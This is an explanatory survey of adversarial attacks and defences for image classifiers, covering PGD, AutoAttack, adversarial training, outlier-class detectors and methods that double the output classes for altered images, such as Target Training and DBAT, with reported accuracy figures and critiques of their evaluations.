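# Separate labels for adversarial examples: doubling a classifier's classes and mapping predictions back

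## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the loss of clean accuracy

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks. Small, deliberate changes to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such altered pictures during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. This makes classifiers harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. Some researchers have tried to reduce that loss by giving altered pictures labels of their own. A ten-class task becomes a twenty-class task, with separate labels for ordinary and altered cats, and both count as "cat" when the classifier is in use.

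### From scores to a prediction

A classifier for $C$ classes is a function that takes a list of numbers $x$, here the colour values of an image's pixels, and returns one raw score per class. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_C$, are called logits. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, an operation called argmax.

Logits can take any value, so a further function, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

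$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

These numbers serve as the classifier's probabilities for the classes. Training also needs a single number that measures how bad a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. The loss is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

Suppose a three-class network gives a picture of a cat the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. The softmax probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the prediction is "cat", and the loss is 0.35. If someone alters the picture so that the logits become 1.4, 1.6 and −1.0, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.43, the loss rises to 0.84, and the prediction changes to "dog". Multiplying the original logits by ten would leave the prediction at "cat" but raise its probability to 0.99995, and this sensitivity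 to scale causes problems for some attacks.

The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. Training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how the loss would change with each parameter, and changes the parameters slightly to lower it. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels and change them slightly to raise the loss.

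### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximizing the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

Formally, an adversarial example is an altered version of an image that the classifier gets right. The altered version must still be a valid image, lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and have a different class as its argmax. The limit $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. The most common distance is $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single colour value. With a budget of 8/255, every colour value in the image can change at once, each by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

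Most experiments in this field use small images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images per class. SVHN contains digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers, also in ten classes. Researchers commonly use the 8/255 budget with all three, as *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) does.

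Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes can alter a network's prediction because networks are close to linear. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, then shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the lead of "cat" over "dog" were a weighted sum of these values, with weights averaging 0.02 in size, changing each value by up to 8/255 could cut that lead by about 1.9, nearly twice the lead in the example above.

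Attacks differ in their goal and in what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong class, from untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks this information and can either query the network and observe its outputs or craft examples against a substitute network, hoping they also fool the original.

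### PGD and AutoAttack

Goodfellow and colleagues' own attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

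Here $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction for each colour value, so every value moves by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. The attack usually starts at a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original. A targeted version instead lowers the loss for the class the attacker wants.

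Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD proved less reliable for testing other people's defences than this conjecture suggested. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a network's logits are very large, the probability of the correct class is so close to one that the computed gradient rounds to zero. PGD then stalls, which makes the network look robust.

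Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is an untargeted version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress slows, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, the gap between the correct class's logit and a target's logit divided by a measure of the spread of the logits. Rescaling the logits leaves this loss unchanged. The attack tries nine target classes, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.
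- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the correct class and a target class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack. It uses up to 5,000 queries of random search and no gradients at all.

An image counts as correctly classified under AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail on that image. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD-CE alone left 79.67% of test images correctly classified, while the full set left 40.22%. Across 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

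Studies of adversarial examples report both clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, since a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

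Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace each image with its worst permitted version:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

$S$ is the set of changes within the budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. In practice the two alternate. For each small batch of images, PGD produces altered copies against the current network, and one training step then updates the parameters to lower the loss on those copies. The next batch is therefore altered against a slightly different network. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale.

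PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so these steps are not guaranteed to solve the min-max problem. In experiments, though, the loss on altered images fell steadily during training. Network size mattered, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes ended up predicting the same class for every image, even though ordinary training worked for them.

The resulting large CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box PGD attack. Black-box attacks were weaker. Under seven-step PGD, the network's accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker had full access to it, 64.2% when the altered images came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on clean images.

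In the formula, the altered image $x + \delta$ keeps the label $y$ of the original image. For example, a picture of a cat that the attack has pushed toward "dog" is still labeled "cat" during training.

TRADES, a widely used variant, makes the balance between accuracy and stability adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: the error on clean images, and the share of images that the network gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to push them across. Their training objective has a matching pair of terms. In the form that *SORA* (2026) gives, it is

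$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\right) \right]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of probabilities and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any change in the output when the input changes within the budget, and the weight $\beta$, usually 6 on CIFAR-10, sets its importance. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

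### The cost in clean accuracy

*Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) gives a direct comparison for one architecture, WRN-34-10, a wide 34-layer network common in this research. The robust accuracy figures come from AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training of the WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.43% | 0% |
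| Adversarial | 85.10% | 51.52% |

Normal training gives the network no protection against adversarial examples. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy to about 50%, but it also more than triples the error rate on ordinary images, from 4.57% to 14.90%. If attacks are rare, the higher error rate applies to nearly every input, while the added robustness helps on very few.

Later methods have narrowed the gap without closing it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with normally trained models of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 points lower on CIFAR-100. Some comparisons used a similar architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. Only ten CIFAR-100 models had exact matches, and their average gap was 13.96 points. On the much easier task of recognizing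 handwritten digits, however, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly improved clean accuracy.

Researchers still debate why the loss occurs. One common explanation involves decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where the prediction switches from one class to another. A simple boundary may separate the training images but cut through the small box of permitted alterations around some of them. Keeping every box on the correct side takes a more convoluted boundary, which may fit new images less well. Another explanation is that some patterns in images are useful for classification but easy for an attacker to disturb, so a network that learns to ignore them loses useful information. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarizes this second explanation, along with a proof that the conflict between robustness and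 clean accuracy is unavoidable for certain data distributions.

At least part of the loss of clean accuracy seems avoidable. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified training images so close to a decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget is enough to change the network's prediction. Altering those images less during training hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its clean accuracy.

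### One label for an image and its altered copy

Several groups have examined whether the labels contribute to the loss of clean accuracy. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) reviews methods that replace the altered image's label with a softer one, such as the probabilities that a normally trained network assigns to the clean original. These methods change how the label's weight is distributed, but they keep the same $C$ classes. TRADES pulls the network's output for the altered image toward its output for the original. This has much the same effect, although TRADES does not label the altered image.

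The assumption that an altered image should keep its original label goes back to the beginnings of adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues described as using a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". The heuristic is obviously right for a human observer, since an altered image of a cat still looks like a cat, but it is less clear whether it gives a network a sensible learning target. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four different methods and attacked each version with PGD. For more than 80% of test images, either all four versions withstood the attack or all four failed, and they put the share of altered images that always fail at up to 40%. They concluded that requiring a shared label is too strict. The overlap shows that the failures have little to do with which of the four methods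 was used. It is weaker evidence against the shared label, because images that are simply hard to classify would produce the same pattern.

Levi and Kontorovich go further and hypothesize that the altered images of a class form their own distribution, distinct enough for the network to learn as a separate class. A defended classifier must output "cat" for both the original picture and its altered copy. Adversarial training usually also assumes that the two must share one label inside the network. Separate adversarial classes remove that assumption.

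## Ways to label adversarial examples, from one extra class to one per natural class

The simplest way to label adversarial examples separately is to add a single class for all of them, so that a ten-class task has eleven classes. Another option is to double the classes by adding one adversarial class for each natural class (each class of the original task). A few schemes label the content of an image and the alteration separately. With a single adversarial class, the classifier can label an altered picture of a cat only as adversarial, while the other schemes let it also label the picture as a cat.

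| Scheme | Outputs for $C$ natural classes | Training label for an altered cat | What the classifier can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | $C$ | cat | it is a cat |
| One shared extra class | $C+1$ | altered | it is altered |
| One extra class per natural class | $2C$ | altered cat | it is a cat, and altered |
| Separate labels for class and for $M$ kinds of alteration | $C+M$ | mostly cat, slightly altered | it is a cat |

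### One class for all adversarial examples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, hypothesized that adversarial examples follow a different distribution from ordinary data. A statistical test supported this, usually detecting the difference from a batch of 50 altered inputs. Because the test can show that a batch contains altered inputs but not which ones they are, they also trained the classifier itself to distinguish them from ordinary data.

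They first trained an ordinary network and generated adversarial examples against it. They then trained a second network with $C+1$ outputs on two-thirds ordinary inputs and one-third adversarial examples. They labeled every adversarial example $C+1$, which they called the outlier class. Unlike standard adversarial training, this procedure generates the adversarial examples only once, against the first network.

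Their main tests used MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They attacked the second network directly and counted each altered image as detected if the network put it in the outlier class, recovered if the network still gave its original class, and an error otherwise. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with budgets on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes a few pixels chosen for their effect on the output.

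| Attack on the MNIST network | Detected | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.2 | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| FGSM, budget 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |

The network almost never recovered the original class except under weak attacks. When Grosse and colleagues computed FGSM images on a different network without an outlier class, using a budget of 0.1, the defended network recovered the original class for 42.67% of the images and detected 55.72% as adversarial. With a budget of 0.275, it detected all of them and recovered none. Recovery in this design seems to mean that the change was too small to push the image out of its own class.

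The extra class modestly reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8% on MNIST and from about 95.4% to 93.4% on a small medical dataset. On MNIST, 0.5% of unaltered test images were classified as outliers. Results were weaker on Android malware, where JSMA still succeeded but had to change an average of 5.8 features per program, up from 2.3.

Protection also depended on which attack generated the training examples. A network trained on JSMA examples misclassified about 3% of FGSM images at a budget of 0.275, while one trained on FGSM examples misclassified 90.37% of JSMA images.

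When all adversarial examples share one extra class, training does not encourage the network to give the original class the second-highest score, though this could happen in principle. An altered cat and an altered truck have the same training target, which puts all its weight on class $C+1$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to any other logit $z_k$ is then $p_k$, the predicted probability of class $k$. Each training step on these examples therefore pushes down the logits of all the natural classes, including the correct one.

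Roos's report *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces* (2022, first released in 2020) uses the same output layer but trains the classifier without adversarial examples. An ordinary classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, so a digit classifier labels even random noise as a digit. Roos added a null class to shrink the regions that belong to the digits. Half of the training samples were null images of up to three kinds: random noise, averages of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled.

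The best of these networks misclassified almost none of the adversarial images in the test, and their accuracy on clean images stayed at about 99%. However, they assigned nearly every image with a perturbation above 0.1 to the null class, including many that a person can read easily. Roos notes that this may be acceptable for some applications. The test was also mild, because Roos computed all the adversarial images against a baseline network trained without null images. An attacker with access to the null-trained network could look for images that avoid the null class.

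### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the one by Grosse and colleagues, and defeated all ten. Their attack looks for the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen target class $t$. It minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

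The first term is the squared $L_2$ distance, the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The second compares the target's logit with the largest of the others, and the constant $c$ balances the two terms. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target's logit has to lead. At $\kappa = 0$ it is enough for the target class to just win, while $\kappa = 40$ calls for a lead of 40. Papers usually call this attack CW-$L_2$.

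A shared outlier class adds one more logit to the inner maximum in Carlini and Wagner's attack loss, which is taken over every class except the target. If the target class's logit is higher than all the others, it is also higher than the outlier class's, so the image is both misclassified and undetected. Carlini and Wagner therefore needed no new attack and ran their existing one on the defended network.

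On MNIST, the outlier class caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker who was unaware of the defence and attacked only the original network. Attacking the defended network directly succeeded every time, and the defence increased the average $L_2$ distance of the attacker's changes by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker who lacked the parameters but trained a similar network on separate data still succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the detector was of little use even against unaware attackers, since catching 70% of adversarial examples meant rejecting 40% of ordinary images. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks of this kind defeat their approach.

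A separate detector beside the classifier did no better. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a single function with $C+1$ outputs, in which the last output is the largest whenever the detector flags the input as adversarial. Their attack again succeeded every time.

### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detection and classification are closely linked, although detection might seem much easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct class or rejects the image.

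Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

1. Run the detector on the input $\hat{x}$. If it gives a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the class of that image.

Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $\hat{x}$. The search must succeed, because the detector accepts the original $x$, which lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ away from $x$. Within that distance the detector gives the correct class to everything it accepts, so the output is correct.

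The search would take far too long on a real network, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that today's robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing time. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 should therefore surprise researchers as much as a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79%.

Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them, including the one by Grosse and colleagues, implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. Grosse and colleagues' results amount to at least 98% robust accuracy on MNIST for perturbations of up to 0.5. That implies a slow classifier with 98% at 0.25, compared with a best known figure of 94%. Most of the 14 papers reported tests only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

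The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. Its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy, because it also rejects ordinary images near a decision boundary. With current techniques, the option to reject inputs seems to about double the perturbation budget a model can withstand, but a network that has to name the correct natural class for every input doesn't have that option.

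### Target Training: a second class for every natural class

Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, doubled the number of classes, with a different purpose from detection. The method, called Target Training, is meant to give an attack a harmless wrong answer to find. In its basic form it uses no adversarial examples:

1. Give the network $2C$ outputs instead of $C$ and leave the rest of it unchanged.
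2. Duplicate every image in each training batch, without altering it.
3. Label the first copy $y$, as usual, and the second copy $y + C$.
4. Train with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on both copies.
5. At inference, add the probabilities of classes $i$ and $i + C$ for each $i$, and predict the natural class with the largest sum.

Step 5 is a mapping rule, which turns $2C$ scores into one of the $C$ natural classes. If "cat" has a probability of 0.49 and its second class has 0.48, the sum is 0.97 and the prediction is "cat", regardless of which of the two probabilities is higher.

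The two copies are identical, so the network gives the same output for both. Their average loss is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(\log p_y + \log p_{y+C})$, which is smallest when both probabilities equal one half. On every ordinary image, a network trained this way therefore gives each of the two classes a probability close to one half and all the other classes probabilities near zero.

Some untargeted attacks search for the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction. On an ordinary network, that change has to move the image across the boundary to a different natural class. With doubled classes, the nearest boundary is the one between $y$ and $y + C$, and almost no change is enough to cross it. The attack stops there because the predicted label has changed, but the mapping rule converts $y + C$ back to $y$, so the final prediction is still correct.

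Lindqvist's published output probabilities fit this account. For ten sample digits from MNIST, the natural class had between 0.43 and 0.78 of the probability and its paired class had the rest. After the CW-$L_2$ attack, the split was within 0.01 of even for nine of the ten, because the attack had moved the images only as far as the boundary between the paired classes.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small network that had a clean accuracy of 84.3% without any defence.

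| Untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 | Target Training | No defence |
|---|---|---|
| CW-$L_2$, confidence 0 | 86.2% | 8.9% |
| CW-$L_\infty$, confidence 0 | 84.2% | 42.0% |
| DeepFool | 86.6% | 9.2% |

DeepFool is another attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. The 86.2% accuracy is for CW-$L_2$ with 100,000 iterations. With 1,000 iterations the accuracy was 85.6%, so the longer attack did slightly less damage. Target Training's accuracy on clean images was 86.7%. These attacks barely lowered it, as one would expect if they hardly changed the images.

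Some attacks do not minimize the perturbation. PGD and FGSM use the full perturbation budget, and CW-$L_2$ at confidence 40 moves the input well past the first decision boundary. For these attacks, Lindqvist replaced the duplicates with adversarial examples generated against the current network during training and labelled $y + C$. To defend against several kinds of attack at once, Lindqvist proposed adding a separate set of $C$ classes for each kind.

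This second version is more similar to later work on paired classes, and it did not preserve clean accuracy. When Lindqvist trained with PGD examples, clean accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.9% for adversarial training with ordinary labels and 84.3% for no defence. With CW-$L_2$ examples at confidence 40, clean accuracy was 77.7% for Target Training and 77.4% for adversarial training. In these small networks, training on adversarial examples reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount with separate labels as with ordinary ones.

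### Attacks that include the merging step

Lindqvist's 2020 paper assumes an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence, but none of its attacks used the pairing between each natural class and its adversarial class. An attacker who knew the pairing would look for a change that moves the prediction to a different pair. The paper also excludes targeted attacks from its threat model, although an attacker aiming for "dog" would have no reason to stop at the second class for "cat".

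Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, made the mapping rule part of the network. A final layer without adjustable weights sums the softmax outputs in pairs, so the complete network has $C$ outputs again. The network uses this layer at inference but not during training. An attack on the complete network can therefore follow gradients through the sum, but moving probability between the two members of a pair does not change the final output.

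Lindqvist tested the defence both ways on CIFAR-10. For each of the last two attacks in the table, the network had trained on adversarial examples from that attack.

| Attack | Computed without the summing layer | Computed on the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| CW-$L_2$, confidence 0 | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| DeepFool | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| CW-$L_\infty$, confidence 0 | 84.2% | 21.3% |
| FGSM | 72.1% | 72.0% |
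| PGD | 76.3% | 7.1% |

Removing the summing layer weakens the attack, because it takes away the attacker's knowledge of the pairing, yet Lindqvist describes this version as the adaptive attack and concludes that the defence withstands it. With the layer included, accuracy under PGD dropped to 7.1%, below the 10.9% of an undefended network and the 76.2% of ordinary adversarial training. The small size of the network, to which Lindqvist attributes this result, cannot fully explain it, because the same kind of network kept 76.3% accuracy when the attack left out the layer.

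The reason CW-$L_2$ and DeepFool gave the same results both times is less clear. Lindqvist ran these two attacks with one software library and the other three with another. The first library may have taken its gradients from below the summing layer in both tests. If so, the 84.8% and 86.6% are weak evidence about an attacker who uses the pairing.

In the 2021 paper, Lindqvist does consider targeted attacks but sets them aside as too weak, reporting that a targeted CW-$L_2$ attack on an undefended MNIST network left accuracy at 98.3%. But Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks succeeded every time on MNIST, even against a network with an outlier class. The difference suggests a problem with how Lindqvist ran or scored the targeted attacks.

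### Other uses of extra outputs

Extra outputs might help a network even if no image ever has their label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Frustratingly Easy Model Generalization by Dummy Risk Minimization*. A CIFAR-10 network, for example, might have 12 outputs instead of 10, with the two extra outputs labeled zero for every training image. Training then only lowers the extra logits, so the network should not assign any image to the added classes.

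They argue that this helps because the extra outputs make the gradients vary more during training. Larger variation should lead training to flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and networks at flatter minima tend to do better on new data. In the derivation, they assume that the extra outputs add random noise to the gradients and that this noise averages zero.

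The measured gains in clean accuracy were mostly tiny. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 went from 82.08% to 82.11% and a ResNet-50 fell from 84.24% to 84.10%. A small vision transformer gained more, from 92.79% to 94.38%. These experiments are a useful control for paired classes. Widening the output layer has little effect on the clean accuracy of ResNets, so any large effect of $2C$ classes on such networks probably comes from the labels.

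Amerehi and Healy (2024), in *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness*, label the content of an image and its transformation separately. With $C$ natural classes and $M$ transformations, such as added noise or a change in contrast, the network has $C + M$ outputs. The label for a transformed image is

$$\tilde{y} = \left[(1-\delta)\,y,\; \delta\, z\right]$$

where $y$ is the usual label with all its weight on one class, $z$ does the same for the transformation, and $\delta$ is a small number drawn at random between 0.05 and 0.1. A noisy picture of a horse might have a weight of 0.93 on "horse" and 0.07 on "noise". An untransformed horse keeps all its weight on "horse". At inference the classifier ignores the $M$ extra outputs and takes the largest of the first $C$.

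If there is only one transformation, this network has $C + 1$ outputs, like the design by Grosse and colleagues, but the labels differ. Most of the label's weight stays on the natural class, so the network learns to classify an altered image as well as to mark it as altered. The original class is therefore lost when the whole label is put on the shared output, not simply because the output layer has $C + 1$ outputs.

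The 2024 experiments used ordinary image transformations for training. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, applied the same labels to adversarial examples from ten-step PGD, with $\delta = 0.03$. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested it with 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255.

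| Training of the ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.13% | 5.94% |
| Adversarial | 67.82% | 29.68% |
| Adversarial, with augmented labels | 73.30% | 67.30% |

If these figures held up, a weight of 0.03 on an extra output would recover about half of the lost clean accuracy and more than double robust accuracy. The gain in robust accuracy is suspiciously large. The adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in Tramèr's survey kept only 30% accuracy under PGD, even at the smaller budget of 5/255. Amerehi and Healy report no results for attacks stronger than PGD, such as AutoAttack, so the new labels may have made the network more robust to PGD than to other attacks.

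### Who came first

Researchers have proposed extra classes several times, often without citing earlier work. Grosse and colleagues credit Nguyen and colleagues (2015) with an earlier outlier class, though it was not tested as a defence against attackers. Neither Roos nor Lindqvist's two papers cite Grosse and colleagues, although both Lindqvist papers cite the paper in which Carlini and Wagner defeated the Grosse defence.

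Doubling the classes and merging them at inference goes back at least to Lindqvist's 2020 paper. One version of the method in that paper labels generated adversarial examples $y + C$. Levi and Kontorovich used the same label scheme in 2023, generating the examples with PGD aimed at a random wrong class. In 2024 Wang and colleagues presented one-to-one pairs of original and "dummy" classes as a new paradigm. Lindqvist had already doubled the output layer, but with labels that put all the weight on one class, while Wang and colleagues divide it between the two classes of a pair. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), a study of how to attack such defences, cites the paper by Wang and colleagues for the approach.

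Amerehi and Healy (2025) cite none of the earlier defences with extra classes. Like Roos and Lindqvist, they compared their method only with standard training methods, so neither study directly compares one shared adversarial class with one for each natural class.

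## Training with hard labels for the adversarial classes

Double Boundary Adversarial Training (DBAT) is the paired-class method that Levi and Kontorovich presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024. It uses hard labels, which put all their weight on one class. An ordinary picture of a cat keeps the label "cat", and its altered copy gets the label "altered cat".

Levi and Kontorovich expected hard labels to involve a trade-off. The boundaries between natural classes should stay almost as simple as in ordinary training, which would protect clean accuracy. But the network also has to learn $C$ new classes, which could make it less robust because their images keep changing as the attack adapts to the current network.

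### The loss

Let $x'$ be the altered copy of an image $x$ with label $y$, and let $p_k$ be the softmax probability of class $k$ among all $2C$ classes. DBAT looks for parameters that make this average small:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ -\log p_y(x) \; - \; \lambda \log p_{y+C}(x') \right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the clean image, and the second is the same loss on the altered copy with its new label. The weight $\lambda$, which is 1 by default, sets how much the altered copies count. Raising it makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images.

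In ordinary adversarial training, the attack raises the same loss that training lowers. DBAT doesn't use this min-max form, which is difficult to combine with hard labels because the perturbation budget also allows an image to be left unchanged. If an attack searched for the permitted image with the highest loss for "altered cat", the original picture would be a strong candidate, because the network has learned to label it "cat". Training would then push the same picture toward both "cat" and "altered cat".

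DBAT avoids this by giving the attack a separate objective. An adversarial class therefore contains only the images that one particular attack produces, rather than every image within the budget. The boundary between "cat" and "altered cat" must run through the small box of permitted alterations around each picture. This is harmless as long as the mapping rule merges the two classes.

### One image through one training step

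On CIFAR-10, DBAT trains a WRN-34-10 for up to 200 passes through the training images, in batches of 128. If "cat" is class 4 of 10, "altered cat" is class 14 of 20. A picture of a cat goes through the following steps:

1. **Target.** The program picks a target class at random from the 18 classes other than "cat" and "altered cat". The target can be a natural class or an adversarial one. Suppose it is "dog".
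2. **Attack.** Targeted PGD takes ten steps against the current network. Each step moves every colour value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the probability of "dog", and no value may end up more than 8/255 from the original.
3. **Relabeling.** The altered copy gets the label "altered cat", regardless of the target and of whether the attack fooled the network.
4. **Update.** The 128 clean images and their 128 altered copies go through the network as one batch, and a single gradient step lowers the loss on all of them.
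5. **Averaging.** The program adds the new parameters to a running average, which it keeps separately from the network in training.

The first step of the published pseudocode has a small error. It excludes classes $j$ and $j+C$, where $j$ is the image's position in the batch, but it should exclude $y_j$ and $y_j+C$, the image's own pair of classes.

As with a shared outlier class, the update in step 4 raises the labeled class's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

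| Class | Clean picture: probability | Push on the logit | Altered copy: probability | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | up 0.10 | 0.15 | down 0.15 |
| Altered cat | 0.03 | down 0.03 | 0.25 | up 0.75 |
| Dog | 0.04 | down 0.04 | 0.55 | down 0.55 |
| All others | 0.03 | down 0.03 | 0.05 | down 0.05 |

The loss is 0.11 on the clean picture and 1.39 on the altered copy, so the altered copy dominates the update. The update mostly raises the probability of "altered cat" and lowers that of "dog", as the defence requires. But it also lowers the probability of "cat" on the altered copy, even though that answer would also have been correct under the mapping rule.

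With hard labels, the loss penalizes confusion within a pair like any other mistake. If the network gave the altered copy a probability of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 for "altered cat", its final prediction would be correct, but the loss would be 3.0. Training therefore partly teaches the network to tell clean cats from altered ones, which the final prediction does not require.

### Why the attack aims at random targets

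*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) already describes training against random-target attacks as the usual practice on ImageNet. Levi and Kontorovich acknowledge that targeted PGD typically does no better than untargeted PGD in standard adversarial training, but they give two reasons for using it with paired classes.

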